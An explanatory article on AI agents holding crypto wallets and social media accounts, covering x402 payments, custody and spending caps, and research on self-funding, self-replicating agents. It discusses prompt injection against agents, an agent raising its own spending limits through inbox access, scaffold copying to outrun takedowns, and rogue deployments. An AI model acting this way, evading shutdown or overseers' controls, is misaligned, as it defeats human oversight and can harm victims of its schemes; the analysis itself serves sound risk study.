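# AI agents with crypto wallets and social media accounts: what they can buy, what they can say, and the risks

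## How an AI agent holds money, posts in public and pays for computing

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Since 2024, developers have given some agents cryptocurrency to spend and social media accounts to post from, and a few have tried to make an agent pay for the server it runs on. The companies that sell the payment software have high expectations for these agents. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told investors in May 2026 that there would soon be "billions of agents transacting", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Other people worry that an agent with its own money and audience would be hard to switch off. Judging either view requires knowing how the parts fit together, and in particular which person or company can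 stop each one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds an agent that follows news about container shipping and posts short summaries from its own X account. The agent runs on a rented server, calls a commercial language model, and pays a scraping service one cent per web page. Its wallet holds five dollars. Readers can send it tips, but it has no readers yet. It would become self-funding if its income covered its running costs.

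### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in and returns text, so it cannot open a web page or send money. The code, prompts and memory files around the model, together called the scaffold, turn it into an agent. In each round, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, notes from earlier rounds, a list of available tools and any new information, such as a reply on X or the contents of a web page. If part of the model's response is formatted as a tool call, such as a request to publish a post or pay for a page, the scaffold runs the call and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop can repeat for months, until someone stops it or a bill goes unpaid.

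The model can only request a payment, which it does by writing a line of text. Ordinary code then carries out or refuses the request, so the developer can set limits in that code. The weakness is that the model receives everything as text in one prompt, including the developer's instructions and strangers' replies on X, and it may follow either. Text from an outsider that an agent treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection. The shipping agent reads replies all day, so anyone with an X account can attempt one.

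### Keys, coins and contracts

A wallet is software that holds a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. The wallet computes a signature from the key and the text of a transaction, such as "pay one cent from this address to that one". Anyone can check the signature against the payer's public address, but it cannot feasibly be produced without the key. The computers that maintain a blockchain, the shared record of who owns what, run this check, confirm that the balance is large enough and record the payment. They cannot detect whether a person, a script or a language model's scaffold requested the signature.

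People who build agents turned to cryptocurrency mostly because a program can open an account without proving its identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, lists the features that bear on AI: transactions are irreversible, anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification, and programs can set the rules of settlement. A bank normally runs an identity check (often called KYC, for "know your customer") before it opens an account, and software has no identity documents. But a program can generate the private key that controls a crypto account in a fraction of a second. The drawback is that no bank can reverse a payment that the agent should not have made.

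The money is usually a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency. USDC, issued by Circle, tracks the dollar. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value that had moved through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of the web request. A memecoin is a different kind of token, with no underlying business and a price that depends on attention, which an agent that posts all day may be able to supply. Truth Terminal, an agent with an account on X, became famous in 2024 through its association with a memecoin.

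A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and move funds according to rules in its code. The shipping agent's developer could, for example, put its money into a contract that releases at most one dollar a day to the agent and lets her withdraw the rest at any time.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), does a related job in hardware. It runs code and keeps secrets that the machine's operator is not meant to read. It can also certify that a particular program produced a particular output, so outsiders need not take the operator's word for it. Allen and colleagues add that this protection comes with important caveats.

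### Who controls the money

Whoever has the private key controls the funds, even if the wallet is called the agent's. In the simplest arrangement, the developer creates a key and saves it in the server's settings, where the scaffold reads it. The x402 Foundation's sample code for buyers, for example, loads the private key from an environment variable, a named value in the machine's configuration. The agent can then pay without anyone's approval. The developer can also pay from any computer that has a copy of the key, and she can empty the wallet whenever she wants. A thief who breaks into the server can do the same. If the agent's tools allow it to read the machine's settings, a prompt injection might get it to reveal the key in public. The only limits are the balance and any checks the developer has written into the scaffold.

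Some services instead tie the wallet to an account that the user already has. Coinbase offers app developers a wallet that people open with an emailed code or a social media login, rather than the long recovery phrase that crypto users traditionally write down. A service can also accept posts from a social media account as payment orders. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had a wallet of this kind attached to its X account. Anyone who controls such an account can spend the money without stealing a key, and where posts count as orders, getting the agent to write the right sentence may be enough. The platform also gains power over the funds, perhaps without seeking it, because a suspended account can no longer give orders.

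Circle's wallet for agents requires an emailed code to open a session, which lasts seven days. By default only the human user receives the code, but Circle says that an agent given access to the inbox can log in on the user's behalf and carry out every wallet operation. Circle also offers spending caps per transaction, day, week and month. It confirms changes to those caps by sending a code to the same email address, so an agent with access to the inbox could apparently raise its own limits. The caps cover transfers of Circle's dollar and euro coins but do not restrict which smart contracts the agent calls, so Circle advises users to add a list of permitted contracts.

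Hosted wallets with spending caps are meant to keep both the key and the limits out of the agent's control. Coinbase announced the best-known one, Agentic Wallets, on 11 February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company complained in its announcement that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". Its product replaces approval of each payment with a limit set in advance. According to Eco, a vendor in the same market, the agent calls a signing interface, and a policy engine checks the request against the caps for the session and for a single transaction before an enclave produces the signature. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* states that the key never enters the prompt or reaches the model. A prompt injection therefore cannot extract the key, but it can still induce the agent to request a bad payment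 that falls under the cap.

In its *FAQ* for one version of the wallet, Coinbase gives example limits of $0.05 per call and $5.00 per session, and says that agents cannot change them. The owner sets the limits by hand after signing in with an emailed code. Coinbase also describes the wallet as non-custodial, meaning that the company does not hold the funds. For the companion command-line version, however, it explains that the private keys stay in its own infrastructure, and that it checks all transfers against the lists of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and blocks any that match. The owner of such a wallet has considerable authority over the agent, but not the sole control that crypto users generally associate with holding their own keys. This is good news for anyone worried about a runaway agent, because Coinbase can refuse its payments.

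The other Coinbase products differ mainly in how much they let an agent do. AgentKit, from 2024, is a toolkit for developers, and Coinbase recommends it for agents that need to deploy smart contracts or call arbitrary ones. Coinbase for Agents followed in June 2026 for people who already use an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Riley (2026) reports in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* that the user connects an existing Coinbase account and lets the agent trade from either an isolated portfolio or the main balance. The agent can also pay for research, data and on-demand computing. On 11 November 2026 the company added Agent Controls, which include a cap on each trade, a cap on the volume traded in 24 hours and an automatic stop once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. According to the company, the agent cannot bypass these limits because they run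 on Coinbase's servers and the user changes them through a login with two-factor authentication (The Paypers, *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*). Coinbase leaves the user with the risk of whatever the agent does within the limits. In early December, EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions* described Wallet MCP, which lets an agent view holdings and send funds. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, has announced similar "virtual wallets" that let an agent spend freely up to a ceiling set by the account's owner.

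The remaining arrangement tries to lock the developer out. A program inside an enclave generates the private key there and never releases it. Outsiders can inspect the enclave's certificate to see which program has the key, and the developer, who has no copy, can move the money only in the ways that program allows. The builders of an agent called tee_hee used an enclave this way so they could claim that its accounts were its own. Coinbase also keeps keys in enclaves, so the hardware alone does not determine who is in control. That depends on who chose the program, whether anyone can replace it, and what it permits.

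A sealed key also does not make an agent independent. Someone still owns the machine and can switch it off, and if the key exists nowhere else, the money may then be lost to everyone. An enclave's certificate shows only that the program ran as written. If a stranger's reply persuades the sealed shipping agent to send its five dollars, the enclave will sign the payment, and the developer can no longer stop it.

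### Who controls the account

The same questions apply to the social media account, but the platform also has control over it. Whatever arrangement lies behind the account, the platform can reset its password, suspend it or delete its posts, whereas nobody can reset a wallet's private key.

Subject to the platform's own control, the person who registered an account usually controls it. The developer keeps the password and the recovery email address, and gives the scaffold an access token, a credential that permits posting without the password. She can revoke the token at any time, which stops the agent from posting but leaves her with the account and its followers. To give up control, she has to hand over both the password and the recovery address, for instance by letting a program in an enclave change them.

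The scaffold may publish whatever the model writes, pass the text through an automatic filter first, or queue drafts for a person to choose from. A reader on X cannot tell which of these happened. A striking post from an account that calls itself autonomous may be the one draft out of twenty that its developer liked, so a post alone is poor evidence of what an agent does unsupervised. A wallet transaction is also poor evidence, because its signature proves only that somebody used the key.

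### One payment, step by step

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 and has since handed it to the Linux Foundation, which develops it as an open standard. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved long ago and almost nobody used. In Coinbase's *How x402 Works* the company divides a payment into eleven steps. For the shipping agent and its scraping service they come down to these:

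1. The scaffold sends the scraping service an ordinary web request for a page.
2. The service's server returns code 402 instead of the page, together with the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain network and the address to pay. USDC has six decimal places, as Polygon notes in its guide for developers, so a price of $0.01 appears as the number 10000.
3. The wallet software checks the price against any limits and signs an authorization. This is a short message with the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, a time window and a number that works only once. In the sample that Avalanche publishes, the amount happens to be exactly one cent and the window lasts 65 seconds.
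4. The scaffold sends the same request again with the signed authorization attached.
5. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks an x402 payment and submits it to the blockchain. If the check succeeds, the server processes the request, and the facilitator submits the transaction, pays the network's fee and waits for confirmation. One completed payment recorded on the blockchain is a settlement.
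6. The server delivers the page, with a receipt.

The agent's signature covers the recipient and the amount, so under the technical specification, *Exact Scheme*, a facilitator can send the funds only to the address the seller named. A seller can also run the checks itself, without a facilitator. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the buyer needs no account, session or API key (the credential that normally identifies a customer to an online service). No person approves the payment either. The agent signs it and the facilitator submits it, and Hodge observes that there is no point between those steps for a bank's usual controls, such as a confirmation step or a hold.

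The price of one cent is realistic, since Levine reports in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that Firecrawl charges that much for a scraping query. Levine is an investor at a16z crypto and has an interest in the market's growth. He bought the data for his article through x402 for a total of $0.47.

At that price, $5 buys 500 queries. In the protocol's units, the wallet starts with 5,000,000 and each query costs 10,000. Each of these queries is within Coinbase's example limits, because one cent is below the cap of five cents per call. The 500th query uses up both the balance and the session limit. The 501st payment fails, so the agent is charged nothing and gets no page. An agent that fetches a page every ten minutes reaches this point after about three and a half days.

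The limits protect less well against a dishonest seller, because they cap the loss but don't check whether a purchase is good. If the scraping service raises its price to six cents, the wallet refuses to pay. At five cents it pays, and 100 queries use up the whole balance without breaking a rule. If the pages are blank, the developer must ask the seller for a refund, because Coinbase leaves refunds to sellers.

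### What the agent buys

Agents now typically use x402 to pay for services such as scraped web pages. Levine also mentions browser sessions, image generation and a service that looks up sales contacts for a few cents a request. These sellers generally take cards as well, but x402 appeals to them because it lets a developer or an agent try the service once without opening an account or subscribing.

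Compute is the purchase that matters most to whether an agent could keep itself running. It includes rented servers, processor time and calls to the model. The shipping agent's example left this out and so understated the agent's expenses. Suppose each round of the loop needs one page and one model call, at a cent each. The $5 now lasts for 250 rounds, which is less than two days at one round every ten minutes. With a server at $5 a month, the agent needs tips of about $3 a day to keep its balance from falling. These prices are invented, and a long prompt to a strong model can cost far more than a cent, but they show why an agent with a wallet still needs an income to keep running. In practice, the developer often pays the server and model bills with her own card, and the wallet covers only small extras.

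Agents can get access to a model in two ways, which differ in who can stop the agent. Commonly, the scaffold sends its prompts to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by the amount of text. The company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can stop the agent by refusing requests or closing the customer's account, even if the agent still has money in its wallet. Alternatively, the developer rents a server with powerful enough processors and loads a model whose weights a laboratory has published. No model company can then stop the agent, but the firm that rents out the server can. That firm charges by the hour, even when nobody replies to the agent's posts.

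An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. What this would involve also depends on whether the agent rents its model or runs on published weights. An agent that rents its model through an interface can copy its scaffold, memory files and perhaps its keys to a second server, but the copy still depends on the same model company and on a credential to pay for the calls. An agent that runs on published weights could in principle copy all of itself if it found a large enough machine and a way to pay for it.

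### Cards and banks as the other route

An AI agent can make purchases without cryptocurrency. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa for its always-on agents, called dots. The user adds a card once, then checks the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real details. Each approval leaves a record of what the user authorized. The wallet is available first to adult subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States. Users keep the usual right to dispute a charge, for example over defective goods.

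Card-based purchasing reverses almost every choice made in x402. A bank has identified the payer, a person approves the purchase, and the card's usual protections apply if it goes wrong. These rules would be impractical for the shipping agent, because its developer would have to scan her fingerprint 500 times to spend five dollars. But OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. If that happens, a card-based agent will work rather like one with a capped crypto wallet, except that a bank will know whose agent it is.

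Card companies also want business from agents that buy computing. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy model calls and other online services within limits that the user sets. Instant Checkout, OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, charged merchants 4% of each sale, attracted few of them and closed in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Banks worry, among other things, that customers will deny having authorized what their agent bought (Fortune, 2026). Even with ChatGPT Wallet, some websites block agents by mistake, and fraud filters reject legitimate purchases. Mastercard, which has its own system for agents, said on its third-quarter earnings call that volumes were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic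 commerce partnership*.

The two routes are also merging. PayBox, which the crypto payments company MoonPay launched in July 2026, gives a Claude or ChatGPT agent a wallet that the user can fill from a bank account or with cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). Hodge counts four competing standards for agent payments. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorized the purchase, ACP from OpenAI and Stripe handles checkout within a conversation, and MPP from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo covers payments between machines. The fourth is x402, which Google has also built into AP2.

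Whether agents need crypto at all is therefore an open question, and the people who answer it most confidently tend to have money at stake. Coinbase receives a share of the income from the reserves behind USDC, and BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?* puts Coinbase's stablecoin revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $307 million, roughly a quarter of its net revenue. Allen and colleagues, who are mostly academics in the field and not hostile to it, see promise in the low fees and in accounts that need no human owner. But they want the crypto community to show with numbers that its payment systems serve agents better than centralized ones do, which is harder than showing that an agent can pay.

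## Why a wallet might make an agent harder to stop: the arguments

The shipping agent's developer, hosting firm, model company and social media platform can each stop it or part of its work, and giving it a wallet doesn't take that power from any of them. Two groups of researchers nevertheless argue that an agent could be harder to stop if it had its own money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, start from the irreversible actions an agent can take on a blockchain. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what happens once an agent no longer needs an owner to pay its bills. Both arguments are mostly about agents that do not exist yet.

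### Four properties of blockchains

Marino and Juels use one example throughout their paper. An owner gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to grow its holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, and people lose money to it. The scheme follows the owner's instruction, but the owner would presumably have ruled it out if they had thought of it.

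They leave the contract's details open, but a simple one (with invented figures) could accept deposits of $10, send $1 of each to the agent's address and promise every depositor $15. It would pay people in the order they joined, using later deposits, and the agent would have nothing more to do after publishing the code. If 100 people join before deposits stop, the contract takes in $1,000. The agent receives $100, the first 60 people receive $15 each, and the last 40 lose $10 each.

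The authors name four properties of blockchains that make this worse than the same scheme run through a bank. The first, which they call sovereignty, is that no institution stands between payer and payee. A bank can freeze a fraudster's account or halt a transfer, and governments rely on this to fight money laundering, but the pyramid contract has no bank that a court could order to step in. The second, immutability, means that nobody can reverse a transaction once the network accepts it, and in most cases nobody can change a contract's code either. The 40 people who lost money cannot get their deposits back, and the contract will keep accepting new deposits even after newspapers expose it.

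Addresses are pseudonymous. Each one derives from a public key and carries no name, so anyone can see $100 arrive at the agent's address without learning who controls it, or whether a person controls it at all. Finally, smart contracts allow trustless transactions. The code pays out automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other or having a court to turn to. A cautious depositor could read the pyramid contract and confirm that it pays in the promised order.

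All four properties have gaps, and Marino and Juels acknowledge most of them. Cryptocurrency usually enters and leaves the blockchain through an exchange or a seller, and those businesses can check identities and refuse customers. Stablecoins have an issuer, and Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. This matters for agents because almost all the value that has moved through x402 is in USDC, Circle's stablecoin. If the pyramid scheme took deposits in USDC, Circle could freeze them, but ether, Ethereum's native currency, has no issuer that could do so.

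Immutability has failed at least once, when Ethereum's participants rolled back a transaction, and a contract's author can include an "escape hatch" that allows later changes. The public ledger also helps investigators. If the agent spends its $100 at a business that checks customers' identities, the business can link the agent's address to a name. Users can avoid some of these controls by choosing businesses that enforce them poorly, as human money launderers do, but an agent would have to learn to do this or a person would have to tell it to. The authors accept that the gaps would make the harms milder, and many of the safeguards they propose depend on them.

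### Three routes to harm

Marino and Juels argue that these properties create three "vectors" of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They claim that none of the three arises when an agent has access only to ordinary money.

In the paper, "autonomy" means how hard it is to prevent or undo what an agent does on a blockchain. While the agent in the example is running, it collects $1 from every new deposit and can spend the money on further schemes. If someone switches the agent off, the contract stays in place and keeps taking deposits. This is the strongest part of the paper because it identifies a harm that would continue after switching off the server, the remedy most people would try.

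In this example, however, the contract is the part nobody can stop, and the agent itself may be as easy to switch off as before. People could also publish such contracts long before agents could, and the authors cite a 2019 study of Ponzi schemes on Ethereum.

They extend the point to activity that looks harmless. An agent might trade cryptocurrency in the usual way, earn a profit and spend it on computing power for a cyberattack. Nobody would have a reason to stop the trading, and it may be impossible to stop. But the agent has to buy the computing power from someone, and they say themselves that control is possible where cryptocurrency is exchanged for goods and services.

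Anonymity could cause two problems. Investigators may be unable to trace the pyramid contract to the agent that wrote it, and so unable to shut the agent down before it writes another. Researchers may also be unable to tell how many such contracts agents have written, since an agent's transactions look like a person's. The worry about tracing seems overstated for typical agents. A human fraudster needs only a laptop, whereas a typical agent runs on a company's server and often calls a company's model, and those companies have customer records and logs. The counting problem is harder to dismiss, because agents could come to make a large share of a blockchain's transactions without anyone being able to measure it.

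Guaranteed payment can attract helpers, an effect the paper calls automaticity. The paper extends its example to assassination. The agent uses its proceeds to bet on the deaths of politicians, then publishes a second contract that offers a bounty for killing them. An assassin would not have to trust the client or even know that the client was a program, and the offer would stand after the agent was gone. A more ordinary helper is a company that sells server time to anyone whose payment clears and doesn't know that the customer is an agent.

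The bounty has a practical weakness because it needs an outside service to cooperate, whereas the pyramid scheme needs only depositors. A contract can count its deposits, but it cannot observe events in the outside world, so the bounty relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts to a blockchain. Allen and colleagues consider a milder crime, a bounty for vandalizing the Washington Monument. To prove later that he did it, the vandal chooses a distinctive detail in advance, in their example a giant red balloon attached to the monument, and submits it to the contract in sealed form. After the crime he reveals the detail, and the contract queries a language model, through an oracle, to check whether news reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon. The oracle's operator could have the model refuse such questions when the contract's code makes its purpose clear, but Allen and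 colleagues warn that someone could set up an oracle that never refuses.

Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents work at scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them and may develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not expect. These points reasonably support the narrower claim that agents change who commits the fraud and how often. An owner who would never think of running a pyramid scheme could end up with one, and an agent could publish a hundred contracts in an afternoon. But once published, the contract harms people just as it would if a person had written it, so Marino and Juels's phrase "categorically new" is probably too strong.

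They also propose that evaluators treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, since someone who has it can easily exchange it for other resources. Compute is the resource that would matter most to an agent's survival.

### An agent that pays its own bills

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to sustain its own operation, and that acts without continuing human participation. It must work without real-time oversight (operational independence) and obtain and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It must also be able to move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence), and to change its tools and behavior when conditions change (adaptive capability).

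The agent they have in mind is not conscious and does not choose its own purposes. Its developer gives it a high-level goal, such as sustained revenue, and it keeps that goal while revising its methods. The developer may then walk away, an arrangement the authors call "launch-and-detach". They arrange the path to such an agent in four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
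|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools, using a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control funds and earn at least as much as it spends | Shutting down its server or closing an account that requires a verified identity |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new servers and pass on its keys, policies and memory | Removing copies faster than the agents create them |
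| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy as platforms respond to it | No single company or owner, according to the authors |

At level 2, a wallet does the most to make an agent harder to stop. But the paper acknowledges that even at this level, shutting down the server disables the agent, however much money it holds.

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost:

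E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the expected revenue, averaged over the possible outcomes. C_op is the total operating cost for the same period. It consists of C_inf, the cost of running the model (inference); C_tool, the charges for outside tools and interfaces; C_cloud, the rent for servers and storage; C_tx, the fees on cryptocurrency transactions; and C_retry, the money wasted on failed attempts and repeats.

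Two figures in the paper allow a rough estimate. In a LinkedIn post, a developer named Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. The AI developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour under certain configurations. At that rate, inference for a 168-hour week would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. If failures added a fifth to the inference bill, C_retry would be $33.60 and the agent would lose $1.60 a week, not counting server rental.

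The two figures come from different systems, so the calculation does not describe any real agent. Both are also self-reported, one by a developer announcing a success and the other by a company selling a model. The blog agent earned its money through a publishing platform, which could presumably have suspended its account. A second agent publishing another 2,000 posts might not earn another $200.

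Meeting the condition would not guarantee survival either, because it concerns averages. An agent that only breaks even on average, with weekly results that vary at random, will eventually exhaust any fixed reserve, a standard result in probability known as gambler's ruin. The agent needs a surplus, and the more its income varies, the larger its reserve has to be. Qu and colleagues mention reserves to absorb bad weeks, but the inequality does not include them.

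They acknowledge that there is little evidence that agents can earn a steady income. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, and note that no comprehensive benchmark yet measures revenue and costs together. But they argue that an agent need not be good at everything, because a profit in one narrow line of work, or only at certain times, would be enough. They add that running costs are falling.

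That seems right, but it creates another problem, because an agent told to maximize revenue may discover that spam or phishing earns more than blogging. Qu and colleagues expect safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. For example, an agent that is $1.60 short every week could cover the shortfall with the fees from two deposits into the pyramid scheme.

### What an agent has to copy

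At level 3 the agent starts working copies of itself, and how hard that is depends on what counts as "itself". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation in July 2023, before agent wallets became common. It covered agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems in the outside world. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists some of the steps METR described, such as writing an agent that calls a model through OpenAI's interface and a script that restarts the agent whenever the server restarts. METR stated that its framework did not require an agent to steal its own weights.

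Stealing the weights would be the hard part. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and needs expensive processors to run. The companies with the most capable models also don't release the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier system would have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and then might need specialized infrastructure to run them.

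An agent that copies only its scaffold avoids all of this. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, to show how little the agent has to copy. A small set of text files defines each OpenClaw agent, and the agent uses a commercial model. To replicate, it copies those files to another machine and runs the framework there. The model company's computers run the model for the copy, as they did for the original.

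An agent that copies only its scaffold depends more on other people's services. If all the copies use one account with one model company, closing that account stops them all at once, whereas a copy with its own weights would keep running. Qu and colleagues observe that some sellers of model access and server time accept cryptocurrency, so a wallet would help with payment, but those sellers could still refuse a customer. The Alignment Forum essay compares scaffold-only replicators to computer viruses, which can do harm and be hard to eradicate. It suggests that natural selection among the copies could make the problem escalate quickly, though it does not present the danger as a likely existential threat. For now, copying a scaffold looks like the more realistic form of replication because it requires much less of the agent.

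### Copies against takedowns

Qu and colleagues express the condition for level 3 as a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agents bring new working copies online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which companies or authorities remove them. As long as λ_spawn is higher than λ_takedown, the family of copies (the authors say "lineage") survives even though individual copies are removed.

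A hypothetical case shows how this condition depends on the agent's income. Suppose, generously, that the blog agent's $32 a week is all profit, and that a new copy costs $96, including its server and starting balance. Each copy can then afford a new one every three weeks, so λ_spawn is about 0.33 per week. If hosting companies take an average of five weeks to find and remove a copy, λ_takedown is 0.2, and ten copies would become about 38, on average, after ten weeks. If the companies take only two weeks, λ_takedown is 0.5, and an average of fewer than two copies would be left after ten weeks.

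Chance matters most when there are few copies. If copying and removal both happen at random at the slower takedown rate, a single copy's line has about a 60% chance (0.2 divided by 0.33) of eventually dying out, even though the condition holds. For ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Finding the first copy early therefore helps much more than finding one of many later.

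This calculation assumes that companies remove copies one at a time and independently, which is far from true of scaffold-only copies. If they share a model account, a bug or an easily recognized style of posting, one decision may remove all of them. They may also compete for the same readers or customers, in which case each new copy reduces the income that pays for the next. The inequality is a sensible way to state the problem, but Qu and colleagues give no measured value for either rate.

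How easily someone can stop an agent and all its copies depends partly on how their wallets are arranged. If every copy has its own wallet and keeps its earnings, the developer gets neither money nor control. If they all share one wallet, the developer can stop the copying by withdrawing the funds, and so could a thief who obtained the key. In a third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet but pays part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, into a wallet it shares with the developer. The authors expect developers to prefer an arrangement that pays them, at least at first. That is mildly reassuring, since investigators can try to trace regular payments to a person.

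### What METR's concern has become

METR's thinking about replication has been influential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites its 2024 work for the idea that replication differs from other dangerous abilities because it would let AI systems operate beyond human control. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks also tracked autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

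At the time, models seemed some way from replicating autonomously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports METR's finding that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. The estimated threshold for autonomous replication was tasks that take weeks. The gap has been closing, but estimates of the speed differ. Allen and colleagues cite METR for a doubling in task length about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites it for a doubling roughly every four months. Starting from GPT-5, task length would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in spring 2027 on the faster trend and in summer 2028 on the slower one. Neither date is a forecast of replication, because a model that fails half its long tasks would not reliably keep itself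 running, and skill at software does not give an agent an identity document.

METR has since assessed agents in a different setting. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge.

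Such a deployment might not need a wallet, because agents inside an AI company already have access to powerful models and computers that the company pays for. METR's conclusion therefore makes it more plausible that agents could run without their overseers noticing, but it provides little evidence on whether an agent could earn enough to rent a server. It also suggests that the most direct way for an agent to escape control might not involve cryptocurrency.

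### The case that a wallet is only a way to pay

Companies that sell agent wallets sometimes claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues include this claim in their list of misconceptions and half-truths about AI and crypto. They trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, the word describes a system that acts on its own perception and learning, which they call intelligence autonomy. For smart contracts, it describes resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which they call execution autonomy. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction. Software can also automate payments through banks and card networks, so this doesn't require a blockchain. A wallet doesn't provide either kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the agent more intelligent and the operator can still switch off the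 model or the server.

This is a good answer to the sellers, and it weakens the more dramatic reading of Marino and Juels. But it does not answer their argument about contracts. A smart contract has the execution autonomy that the agent lacks, and a wallet lets the agent publish one. The shipping agent's pyramid scheme would remain even if the agent disappeared.

Their claims about an agent that nobody can disable also assume that the agent is itself decentralized, with its program running in secure enclaves across a network of machines. Such an agent might be hard to shut down, but mainly because of the network. Elsewhere in their survey, Allen and colleagues also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" and ask how anyone could detect and shut down an agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene. Juels is an author of both works, and they are compatible if the wallet is considered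 separately from the machines that run the agent.

Blockchains can also restrict agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that a smart contract can enforce a spending limit. Because the contract cannot be altered, an agent allowed a dollar a day cannot raise its limit to two.

Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that companies can still shut agents down. They say central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries, and its wallet spares it from relying on one sponsor. They concede a lot here, since many harms depend mainly on prevalence. They add that rare things can have large effects, as early malware and botnets did. But malware ran on computers that its victims paid for, while a self-funding agent has to find customers as well as avoid removal. Their case for a lasting population depends on these two conditions, and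 they have not shown that any agent meets them.

A crypto wallet could make an agent harder to stop than a card or bank account would, because it need not have a named holder. The holder of a card or bank account normally receives the statements, can dispute the charges and will probably cancel the card if an agent runs up a bill. Allen and colleagues count resistance to censorship among the attractions of blockchain payments, but that resistance would also make it harder to block a runaway agent's payments. Most of this difference disappears if the agent uses a Coinbase wallet filled with USDC, because Coinbase can refuse the transfer and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins.

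The self-funding argument holds up best for neglected agents. Today an abandoned agent usually stops by itself, because its developer's card expires and the hosting firm shuts down the server over the unpaid bill. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own hosting would keep running until somebody noticed it and decided to act. The hosting firm could still shut it down at any time, but an unpaid bill would no longer prompt the firm to do so.

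## What payment records show about how much agents spend

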